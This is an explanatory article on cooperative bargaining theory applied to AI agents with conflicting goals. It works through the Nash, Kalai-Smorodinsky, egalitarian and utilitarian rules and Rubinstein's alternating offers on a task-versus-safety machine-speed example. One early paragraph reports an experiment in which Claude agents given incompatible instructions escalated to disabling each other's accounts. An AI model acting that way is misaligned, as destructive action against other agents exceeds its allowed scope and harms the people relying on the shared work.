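# Cooperative bargaining between AI agents with conflicting priorities

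## What agents bargain over when they share a task

Cooperative bargaining is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It deals with parties who can all gain by acting together but disagree about which joint action to take, such as an employer and a union settling a wage. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way" and asked how much each should expect to get. In his worked example, Bill and Jack barter a ball, a bat and a toy.

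The same situation now arises between pieces of software. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden et al., 2023) describes a drone that carries a donor organ between hospitals. One component plans the quickest delivery. Another, written separately, forces a landing when the battery runs low. When turbulence drains the battery mid-flight, the first component commands the drone to fly on and the second commands it to land.

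*When AI Agents Clash*, a news report, describes a similar conflict between language-model agents. In an experiment, Anthropic researchers put three Claude agents to work on one software project, gave them incompatible instructions, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and escalated to disabling rival accounts. Anthropic has warned more generally that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might cause bad results when many agents interact.

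A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from all those the parties could reach. To apply the rule, someone must first specify the possible agreements, how much each party values each one, and what happens if the parties fail to agree.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In the cases above, it is software acting for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when an agent's interests differ from its principal's, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) notes that this often happens in organisations. Bargaining theory sets this problem aside and starts from the objectives the agents actually have. Two badly built agents can therefore reach a bargain that satisfies their own objectives but serves neither principal.

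An agent's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own objective. A ranking of outcomes is not enough, because agents also have to choose between gambles. Nash borrowed a construction from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in which the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a fair coin flip between its best and worst outcomes, the utility of the sure outcome is halfway between the other two. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, describes the same preferences. Two agents' utilities therefore can't be compared without a common scale, even if both are 0.5.

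Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, models a negotiation mathematically by listing the possible agreements and the outcome of disagreement, then replacing each with the utilities it gives the parties. The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the agents can reach by acting together. The *fallback*, which the literature calls the disagreement point, is what each agent gets if they reach no deal. An agreement needs everyone's consent, but any one agent can bring about the fallback by refusing, so no agent has a reason to accept less than its fallback.

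An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change could improve it for one agent without making another worse off. In an inefficient deal, at least one agent could have done better without any other agent losing.

### The speed of a shared machine

Suppose two agents control one machine and have to set its speed x, anywhere from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). The task agent pursues output, and its utility is x. The safety agent tries to avoid accidents, and its utility is 1 − x². The danger, x², grows slowly at first and then steeply, as the energy of a moving part does. If the agents don't agree on a speed, their conflicting commands jam the machine. A jammed machine produces nothing and is as dangerous as one at full speed, so both agents get a utility of 0. The fallback is therefore (0, 0), with the task agent's utility written first. A different fallback would change the terms each agent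 could insist on.

On a graph with the task agent's utility on the horizontal axis and the safety agent's on the vertical, the pair of utilities is (0, 1) when the machine is stopped. As the speed rises, the pair moves right along a curve that is almost flat at first and then falls more and more steeply, passing through (0.5, 0.75) at half speed and reaching (1, 0) at full speed. Every point on the curve is Pareto-efficient, since going faster hurts the safety agent and going slower hurts the task agent. The same increase in speed hurts the safety agent more when the machine is already running fast. Raising the speed from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the safety agent's utility by about 0.002, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by about 0.018, nearly nine times as much for the same extra output.

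Both agents are better off at any speed strictly between the two ends than in the jam, so both gain from a deal. But they rank the possible deals in opposite order.

The same curve appears in examples without machines. Kıbrıs derives it from a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the candidate's import tariff, with the candidate in the role of the task agent and the Union in that of the safety agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, derives it from two people dividing a pie, one of them averse to risk. In Nash's framework these are all the same bargaining problem, because they share a feasible set and a fallback, so any given rule must treat them alike. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature. It matters particularly for safety, because whatever distinguishes an injury from a tariff or a slice of pie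 can affect the bargain only through the utilities and the fallback that somebody wrote down.

### Bargaining, coordination and dilemmas

Bargaining is one of several problems that can make cooperation hard, and they have different remedies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these problems using small games in which two players each choose between two actions.

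In a pure coordination game with two actions, both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they do not. The two efficient outcomes are equally good for both players. For example, two delivery robots that meet head-on in a corridor can each keep to their own left or right, and they pass safely if both make the same choice. They can still collide, for instance if noise disrupts their communication, but either convention would work.

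In Baumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. The outcome (4, 0) is efficient, as is (3, 3), but the exploited player would do better under mutual defection and has no reason to agree to it. Since the payoffs are symmetric, (3, 3) is the obvious deal, but the players have no way to enforce it.

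A bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes, which the agents rank differently. Stastny and colleagues use a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Going to Bach gives them payoffs of 3 and 2, going to Stravinsky gives 2 and 3, and going separately gives both nothing. Because the game is symmetric, flipping a fair coin that both can see is a natural way to choose. If the payoffs are instead (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the game is no longer symmetric. Bach then has the larger total while Stravinsky is more equal, and reasonable people could defend either.

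The shared machine is an example of this last, asymmetric kind. The agents can reach (0.5, 0.75) but not (0.75, 0.5), because a speed of 0.75 leaves the safety agent with only about 0.44, so they cannot settle the matter by appealing to symmetry. Real tasks can also combine the difficulties. Stastny and colleagues built one learning environment that is both a bargaining problem and a social dilemma, so the agents have to find a deal and then resist the temptation to cheat on it.

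### Assumptions of the cooperative theory

Nash acknowledged that he was idealising when he assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. In the speed example, the task agent knows that the safety agent's utility is 1 − x², so it doesn't have to rely on the safety agent's own report.

The parties must also know the fallback, meaning what each gets if they don't cooperate. Nash set both utilities to zero at that point, which is allowed because each utility scale's zero can be chosen freely. Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers of learning agents have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit. The speed example has a definite answer only because its description includes what a jam delivers and how dangerous it is.

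Agreements must also be binding. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, used the word "cooperative" because the two parties can discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan, which the theory assumes is enforceable. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, the economist John Harsanyi credits Nash with distinguishing cooperative games, in which players can fully commit themselves, from non-cooperative games, in which they cannot. A deal to run the machine at half speed would be binding if a controller locked the machine at that speed, but not if the task agent could raise the speed afterwards. Nash also proposed connecting the theories of cooperative and non-cooperative games by modeling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game, with each offer and reply as a move.

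The remaining assumption is that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Many real choices meet this condition only if the agents can use lotteries. If the machine had only two settings, stopped and full speed, the agents could reach only (0, 1) and (1, 0) without a lottery. An agreement to flip a fair coin between the two settings is worth 0.5 to each agent in expectation, and by changing the odds they can reach any point on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) constructs a feasible set in this way for two self-interested agents, who agree on a probability distribution over their joint strategies and then draw a joint strategy from it.

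With a continuous dial, the agents in the speed example hardly need lotteries. The coin flip gives (0.5, 0.5), while running at half speed gives (0.5, 0.75), which is just as good for the task agent and better for the safety agent. Because the curve bulges outward, for any gamble between two speeds, some fixed speed in between is at least as good for both agents. Lotteries that include the jam fill in the area under the curve, which makes the set convex but adds no better deals.

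Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to settling such conflicts with a coin flip. In one example, an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and Nash's solution prescribes a coin flip. But if the arbitrator is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, the value of the flip is the average of the values of its two results, so the arbitrator could never strictly prefer it to choosing the better result directly. The usual answer is that a fair chance is worth something in itself. Peitler replies that people who care about the procedure already get utility from a public coin flip, so the arbitrator can count that utility as part of the results. The dispute matters for all-or-nothing choices, and much less for a machine with a dial, which allows settings in between.

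### Why use a bargaining rule at all

A designer could give both agents one shared objective, such as the sum of their utilities, instead of having them bargain, but someone would still have to decide how much output is worth how much danger. This is because the units of each agent's utility are arbitrary. Doubling all of the safety agent's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged but lowers the speed with the highest total. Bargaining rules also require judgement. Garrido-Merchán describes them as different ways to combine several objectives into one, and calls the choice among them a choice of axiom. They do provide an explicit principle for combining the objectives, and a fallback that protects each agent from a deal worse than no deal.

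The other alternative is a fixed chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the company's rules for its models as of March 2026, gives each instruction a level of authority, and the higher level wins in a conflict. This is plainly right for some conflicts, because no user's wish should be weighed against a refusal to help build a bomb. On the shared machine, though, a strict ranking leads to one end of the curve or the other. The machine never moves if the safety agent ranks higher, and it always runs at full speed if the task agent does.

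Chu and colleagues make the same complaint about "winner-takes-all" methods in drones. If safe landing always has priority, the drone lands and the organ may expire. They prefer to relax both requirements a little. The drone could fly more slowly to save charge and begin landing at 8% battery instead of 10%. The operator can still set a minimum for this threshold, say 5%. Their software looks for the smallest relaxation that removes the conflict. This is not one of the classical bargaining rules.

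There is also a case for handing everything to a single decision-maker. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

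Conflict of interest explains only part of that gap, since many agents in the larger teams never acted. In another setting, the advantage reversed. Four users' agents were competing to get their code into a release before a deadline, and a coordinator secured 92% of the achievable value. Separate Opus 5 agents with no coordinator reached about 97% when the researchers gave them the release manager's order of priorities.

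That rule came from a release manager whose authority covered all four users. Stastny and colleagues consider a harder case, in which two companies train their negotiating systems separately and deploy them without consulting each other. Neither company is likely to let the other's coordinator make its decisions. They might still agree on a bargaining rule, although the well-known rules would set the shared machine to different speeds.

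## Four rules for choosing an agreement

One well-known rule sets the shared machine's speed to 0.577, two others set it to 0.618, and a fourth sets it to 0.5. Each rule is a formula that economists defend with axioms, which are general properties a good rule should have. If only one formula has every property on a list, anyone who dislikes that formula must say which property is wrong.

### The Nash solution

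The Nash solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over the fallback, (u − d)(v − e), where u and v are the agents' utilities under the agreement and d and e are their utilities under the fallback. On the machine the fallback is (0, 0), so the product is x(1 − x²), or x − x³. Its slope, 1 − 3x², is zero at x = 1/√3, about 0.577. The task agent gets 0.577 and the safety agent gets 0.667. At that speed, a small change that raises one agent's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%.

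In the barter between Bill and Jack, Bill owns five objects, Jack owns four, and each assigns a numerical value to every object. Nash found that the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 by his own values and Jack gains 5 by his.

Four axioms lead to the product. *Efficiency* requires a Pareto-efficient agreement. *Symmetry* requires equal gains when swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged. Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. *Scale invariance* requires the agreement to stay the same when one agent's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant. Nash didn't list this as an assumption, because he had treated the units of utility as arbitrary from the start.

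*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the agents to keep their agreement when only other options are removed. Suppose they would settle on 0.577 with every speed available, and a regulator then caps the speed at 0.7. They must still choose 0.577. Nash argued that two rational people who agree on a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains. The promise reduces their options without giving them a reason to change the bargain.

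### Why only the product is left

Nash's proof begins by rescaling each agent's utilities so that the product-maximising agreement is worth 1 to each agent. On the machine, that means dividing the task agent's utilities by 0.577 and the safety agent's by 0.667. In these units, no feasible agreement can have a total above 2. If one did, the agents could use a lottery that picked it with a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected utilities would be above 1, contradicting the fact that 1 is the maximum.

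The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u + v = 2. We can enclose it in a larger, symmetric set that has part of this line as its upper edge. Efficiency requires an agreement on the line, and symmetry requires equal gains, so the answer for the larger set is (1, 1). The smaller, feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence its answer is the same. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units, where (1, 1) is the speed 0.577.

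Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, sketch another derivation that shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. Independence, efficiency and a continuity condition together imply that the rule ranks all possible pairs of gains on one scale and picks the best pair available. Scale invariance means that doubling one agent's gains in two outcomes can't reverse their ranking. Doubling a number adds a constant to its logarithm, so the ranking can depend only on differences between logarithms and must follow a weighted sum of them. That sum is the logarithm of the product of the gains, with each gain raised to the power of its weight. Symmetry makes the weights equal.

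The symmetry axiom is harder to justify than it looks because it concerns utilities rather than the things people bargain over. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, compares two negotiations between risk-neutral people. In the first, each person could get up to $4. In the second, one person could get up to $16 and the other up to $4. Dividing the first person's dollars by four in the second negotiation makes the two problems identical in utilities, so Nash's axioms must treat them alike. The result is $2 each in the first negotiation, and $8 and $2 in the second. Equal bargaining skill is a good reason for the even split, but much less clearly a reason for the uneven one. de Clippel shows that Nash's result can still be derived from actual goods and preferences by adding the requirement that preferences about unavailable outcomes make no difference.

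### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Nakada and Nakamura cite an objection by the economist William Thomson that if a loss of options falls mainly on one agent, the compromise should arguably move against that agent. The cap of 0.7 removes only high speeds, which the task agent prefers, but the safety agent gets no benefit from this under the Nash solution.

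Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule in which such options affect the outcome. An agent's largest gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than the fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest gains. On the uncapped machine both largest gains are 1, so the rule requires x = 1 − x², which gives a speed of 0.618. The cap lowers the task agent's largest gain to 0.7, so the condition becomes x/0.7 = 1 − x² and the speed drops to 0.515.

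The rule satisfies a *monotonicity* axiom instead of independence. Suppose one agent's largest possible gain stays the same, but at every level of that agent's utility, the other agent can now get at least as much as before. The axiom requires that the other agent not end up worse off.

The Nash solution can break this requirement. Suppose an engineer fits a guard to the machine. The guard changes nothing up to a speed of 0.4, but above that the danger now rises in a straight line to only 0.64 at full speed, instead of 1. A jam is as bad as before. Above 0.4, the safety agent's utility is now 1.16 − 0.8x, which is always higher than before. Under the Nash solution, the speed rises from 0.577 to 0.725 and the danger rises from 0.333 to 0.42, so the safety improvement leaves the safety agent worse off. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the speed rises only from 0.618 to 0.644, and the danger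 falls from 0.382 to 0.356.

One defence of the Nash result is that the guard reduces the danger added by extra output, so it is reasonable to produce more, but this may not persuade the principal who paid for the guard.

However, the axiom doesn't protect an agent from every new option. If the regulator lifts the cap of 0.7, the Kalai-Smorodinsky speed rises from 0.515 back to 0.618, and the safety agent's utility falls from 0.735 to 0.618. The axiom allows this because the task agent's largest gain has changed.

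For two agents, the Nash solution is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that satisfies independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. A designer who wants both independence and monotonicity has to give up efficiency, symmetry or scale invariance.

The choice of rule also affects how much an agent loses by being risk-averse. In Garrido-Merchán's pie example, two risk-neutral people would split the pie equally under either rule. If one of them is instead risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of their share, that person gets 33% under the Nash solution and 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

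### The egalitarian solution

The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain over the fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, treats it as one of a family of rules that fix the ratio between the agents' gains. Another rule in the family might give one agent two units of gain for every unit the other gets. On the machine, equal gains again mean x = 1 − x² and a speed of 0.618. This matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky result only because both agents' largest gains are 1.

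The equal-gains rule is monotonic in a stronger sense. If the fallback stays the same, enlarging the feasible set cannot make either agent worse off, whichever agent the new options favour. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the idea to games in which subgroups of players can also cooperate. They showed that, given some other weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones.

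This guarantee can reduce efficiency. With speed capped at 0.5, the task agent can't get more than 0.5, while the safety agent gets 0.75 at that speed. Making their gains strictly equal would require making the machine more dangerous for no benefit. Accepting (0.5, 0.75) instead helps the safety agent without hurting the task agent, but it gives up the guarantee, because if the regulator then lifts the cap, the speed rises to 0.618 and the safety agent is worse off.

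Kalai also used an axiom about bargaining in stages to single out this family of rules. Suppose the agents have agreed on the coin flip for the two-setting machine, which is worth 0.5 to each. An engineer then installs a dial, and the agents bargain again with the coin flip as their new fallback. Equal gains lead to 0.618, the same as if the dial had been there from the start. The Nash solution leads to about 0.608 in two stages, but 0.577 when the agents bargain only once, with the dial already installed. Kalai-Smorodinsky also leads to about 0.608 in two stages, compared with 0.618 when they bargain once. Under those two rules, an agent can therefore gain by influencing the order in which options come up.

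### The utilitarian rule

The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. For the machine, the sum is x + 1 − x². It is largest at half speed, where its slope, 1 − 2x, is zero. At that speed the task agent gets 0.5 and the safety agent gets 0.75.

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) contains the rule's best-known defence. Harsanyi assumed that judgements about the good of society should follow the same principles of rational choice under risk as an individual's preferences. If society must also be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social welfare has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is because the value of a gamble must be the average of the values of its outcomes, both for society and for each person, and sums preserve averages while products do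 not.

This difference matters for Peitler's indivisible item. If having the item is worth 1 and missing out is worth 0, the product of the two people's expected gains is 0.25 if they flip a coin for it and 0 if either person simply gets it. The sum is 1 in all three cases.

The utilitarian rule ignores how the total is divided, and its formula doesn't include the fallback, so without an added restriction it can choose a deal that one agent would refuse. The guard also strongly affects its choice. Above a speed of 0.4, the sum becomes 1.16 + 0.2x, which keeps growing up to full speed. The safety agent's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.36.

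The rules disagree much less when the agents can make side payments in something that both value at a constant rate. Nash considered this case too. If the numbers in Bill and Jack's barter are dollar values, the best trade gains them $18 in total, and a payment from Bill can then leave each of them $9 better off. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give this even split. The utilitarian rule also requires the $18 trade but allows any division of the money.

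| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes, with a fair tie-break | No | Yes | No |

"Weak" efficiency means that no other agreement is better for both agents, although one of them might still gain without making the other worse off. Monotonicity here is the Kalai-Smorodinsky version.

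### Doubling one agent's units

If the task agent's programmer starts counting output in half-units, the agent's utility becomes 2x instead of x, but the machine and both agents' preferences stay the same.

The Nash product doubles at every speed, so its peak stays at 0.577. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the task agent's largest gain doubles along with its gain at each speed, so the fractions don't change and neither does the chosen speed. The egalitarian condition becomes 2x = 1 − x², which gives x = √2 − 1, or 0.414. The utilitarian sum becomes 2x + 1 − x², which rises until x = 1, so the machine runs at full speed and the safety agent gets no more than it would from a jam.

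| Rule | Original speed | Task agent's units doubled | Safety agent's units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.414 | 0.781 |
| Utilitarian | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Scaling up an agent's utilities affects the outcome under two of the four rules. It gives the agent more influence when the rule maximizes the sum of utilities, but less under the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains, because the agent already appears to be doing well. A programmer who doubled the safety agent's utilities to make the machine safer would therefore make it less safe under the egalitarian solution.

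The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant, as the table shows, because it compares fractions, which have no units. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly describes it as not scale invariant.

Summing utilities or equalising gains therefore makes sense only if a unit of one agent's utility means the same as a unit of the other's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison that people often confuse. One can compare levels, by asking who is better off, or differences, by asking who would gain more from a change. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is comparing differences. A sum of utilities requires only comparable differences, since moving the zero of one agent's scale adds the same amount to the total for every outcome, so it doesn't change their ranking. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off person, as in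 the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, requires comparable levels. The egalitarian bargaining solution requires only comparable differences, despite its similarity to Rawls's principle, because it measures gains from the fallback.

Harsanyi thought that people can make such comparisons, though with errors. He argued that the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility, so differences between people come, in principle, from their circumstances and personal characteristics, such as upbringing and genes. One person can therefore estimate how another would feel in a given position. A task agent and a safety agent have no such laws in common. One programmer chose the scale for output and perhaps another chose the scale for accidents, so no fact about the two programs determines the exchange rate between them. Someone has to set that rate by asking what output and accidents are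 worth to the people affected.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't require an exchange rate between the principals' utilities, which is useful when two principals would never agree on one. But the rate doesn't affect either solution even when everyone knows it. If all the safety agent's utilities become a hundred times larger because the possible accident is now fatal, both rules select the same speed as before.

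### Unequal bargaining power

Without the symmetry axiom, the argument from logarithms leads to the weighted Nash solution, which maximises (u − d)ᵃ(v − e)ᵇ, where the weights a and b are positive, add up to 1 and can differ. Economists usually interpret these weights as bargaining power. On the machine, equal weights give a speed of 0.577, as before. The speed is 0.447 if the safety agent has twice the task agent's weight, and 0.707 if the task agent has twice the safety agent's weight.

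Unlike weights in a sum, these weights have the same effect whatever units each agent's utility is measured in. In a sum, giving the task agent a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling its utilities, so the weight means nothing until someone fixes the units. In a weighted product, doubling the task agent's utilities multiplies the whole product by the constant 2ᵃ, which doesn't change the best speed. A designer can therefore give safety extra priority without first deciding how much output an accident is worth, but still has to justify the exponents.

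Nakada and Nakamura propose a family of rules that can allow for doubt about the exponents. One version counts a change as an improvement only if it is one under every weighting in some range, and keeps every agreement that can't be improved upon. If the range runs from double weight for safety to double weight for the task, all speeds between 0.447 and 0.707 remain acceptable. The agents would need some other way to choose among them, but the rule still excludes 0.3 and 0.9.

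### Rubinstein's alternating offers

None of the axioms describes how two self-interested agents would reach the chosen agreement. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied one procedure in which two players divide a pie. One player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and the bargaining continues with no time limit.

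Delay lowers the value of a deal. In the simplest version, each round of waiting multiplies that value by a factor δ between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means more patience. Let s be the share that a proposer can expect. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and can then expect s, which is worth δs now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δs, and has no reason to offer more. The proposer keeps the rest, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6% and the responder immediately accepts the other 47.4%.

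Rubinstein's model allows only threats that a player would have reason to carry out if the other player ignored them, a condition game theorists call subgame perfection. Without this condition, a player could commit to refusing anything below 80%, and the other player's best reply would be to accept 20%. The same would be true of any other figure, but only one division satisfies the condition.

The same method works on the shared machine if the machine stays jammed while the agents argue. Suppose the task agent always proposes a speed a and the safety agent always proposes a lower speed b. Each proposal gives the other agent just enough that it gains nothing by refusing, so b = δa and 1 − a² = δ(1 − b²). Solving these equations gives a = 1/√(1 + δ + δ²).

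| Patience per round (δ) | First proposer's share of a pie | Speed if the task agent proposes first | Speed if the safety agent proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.607 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.580 | 0.574 |

As the loss from delay shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and both proposed speeds approach 0.577, the Nash solution. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain why in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Moving from the task agent's proposal to the safety agent's multiplies the task agent's utility by δ and divides the safety agent's by δ, so both proposals have the same Nash product. They lie on opposite sides of the speed that maximizes the product, and they converge on it as δ approaches 1.

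The advantage of being more patient doesn't disappear in this way. A player with a δ of 0.9 bargaining against one with a δ of 0.8 gets 71% of the pie when proposing first and 64% when proposing second. As the rounds become very short, the patient player's share approaches 68% whoever starts. Binmore and colleagues show that the limit is a weighted Nash solution in which each player's exponent is inversely proportional to that player's discount rate. If the safety agent discounts delay at twice the task agent's rate, the machine runs at 0.707. For software agents, this bargaining power may be just a parameter in a configuration file. Garrido-Merchán argues that a negotiation result means almost nothing unless the report includes the protocol and the discount factor.

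### What alternating offers justify

The model gives a reason to expect something close to the Nash solution when two well-informed, self-interested agents trade offers quickly. The utilities and the fallback have to match whatever pushes the agents to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two such pressures, impatience (as in Rubinstein's model) and the risk that talks will break down for good after a refusal. With a small risk of breakdown and no impatience, the result approaches the ordinary Nash solution with equal exponents, and the fallback is what the agents get after a breakdown. This case is closer to Nash's original theory, where utilities describe attitudes to risk. When impatience is the only pressure, the utilities have to describe attitudes to delay, and the fallback is what the agents get if they argue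 forever.

Rubinstein also studied players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of a percentage, which leads to a different division. If the first proposer loses 1 cent per round and the other player loses 2 cents, the first proposer takes the whole pie. Making both losses tiny doesn't bring the division closer to the Nash solution, because it depends only on how the two losses compare.

The model also isn't a theory of fairness. Binmore and colleagues write that it has only "peripheral relevance" to what agreement is just or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. A company that controls both agents on the machine is in the position of an arbiter and could set the speed itself. It would have only a weak reason to choose 0.577 because two selfish negotiators would have agreed on it. That reason is stronger when the agents have different owners, since an agent that expects to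 do better by haggling may refuse to adopt another rule.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same kind of support as the Nash solution. Binmore and colleagues describe a game by the economist Hervé Moulin that leads to it. The players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and the winning bid sets the probability that a later counter-proposal will take effect if the opener accepts it. Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense.

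The prediction of a single outcome is also fragile. With three players who take turns and must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium once δ is at least 0.5. Even with two players, the result can fail if offers come in coarse steps. When the players divide a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, Binmore and colleagues report that every division is possible again. They thought this would rarely matter, because people usually measure money more finely than they measure their own patience. The opposite might be true of software agents. Two programs that exchange offers every millisecond lose almost nothing by waiting one more round, but they may be bargaining over the speed of a machine that has only ten settings.

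## Bargains computed by an algorithm

Early research on cooperating programs usually assumed that they shared a goal. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped this assumption in *Deals among Rational Agents* (1985), which modelled programs with different goals that could exchange promises and commit to a joint plan. Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin later studied step-by-step ways to reach such a deal. In their monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time. The talks succeed if either agent rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. Otherwise, in the next round, each agent must either repeat its proposal or offer the other a better deal. If neither offers a better deal, the talks fail.

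The protocol doesn't specify which agent should concede. A common strategy, which goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, divides an agent's loss from accepting the other's proposal by its loss if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller ratio concedes. Suppose the task agent on the shared machine proposes a speed of 0.9 and the safety agent proposes 0.3. The task agent would lose 67% of the utility it is asking for by accepting 0.3, and the safety agent would lose 79% by accepting 0.9, so the task agent concedes. Under this rule, the agent whose proposal has the smaller Nash product always concedes. Here the product is 0.171 for the task agent's proposal and 0.273 for the safety agent's. If the concessions are small, the proposals therefore approach 0.577, the Nash solution.

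To apply this strategy, each agent needs to know the other's utilities. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) note that classical negotiating programs either have direct access to the opponent's utility function or estimate it over repeated exchanges. But a program that has both utility functions can calculate the agreement without negotiating.

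### Searching for the largest Nash product

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) builds this calculation into programs that learn to negotiate by playing many games. The programs maximise the logarithm of the Nash product, which is largest at the same agreement as the product itself but has a more convenient shape.

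Suppose the agents run the machine at half speed with probability p and let it jam otherwise. Their expected gains are 0.5p and 0.75p, so the product is 0.375p². This curves upwards as p grows, and most standard solvers have trouble maximising functions that curve upwards. Its logarithm is a constant plus 2 log p, which curves downwards. The logarithm of the product also curves downwards for lotteries over any other set of joint strategies, so a program can start with equal probabilities and repeatedly take a small step in the direction of steepest increase. After each step, it moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that if every deal is better than no deal by at least some fixed margin, the remaining shortfall is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of steps.

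The slope of the logarithm of a gain is one divided by the gain. A change in utility for an agent gaining 0.1 therefore influences the search ten times as much as the same change for an agent gaining 1.

This search is one part of a larger training loop, which keeps a pool of strategies for each player and plays them against each other to fill in a table of payoffs. The program uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents, trains a new strategy against it, and adds that strategy to the pool. The Nash solution is one way to choose the mixture. Li and colleagues compared it with others on Colored Trails, a game in which three players trade coloured chips to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Five of the six methods whose results came closest to Pareto efficiency used the Nash solution.

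The Nash product can also be used to choose moves. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play chess and Go, simulates many ways the game might continue. It passes each result back to the moves that led to it and explores promising moves more often. The result is normally the player's own score, but Li and colleagues also tried using the product of both players' scores. Since the other player's preferences are hidden, a neural network estimates them from the moves so far, and each simulation starts from one such estimate.

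They tested the programs on Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points across the whole pool, and both score 0 if they don't agree within ten turns. The researchers selected the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest of more than 100 trained agents, and added one that had learned by playing against itself without any search. These five played 547 games against 129 people, who earned money for their points.

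| Agent | People's average score | Agent's average score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
| Most cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
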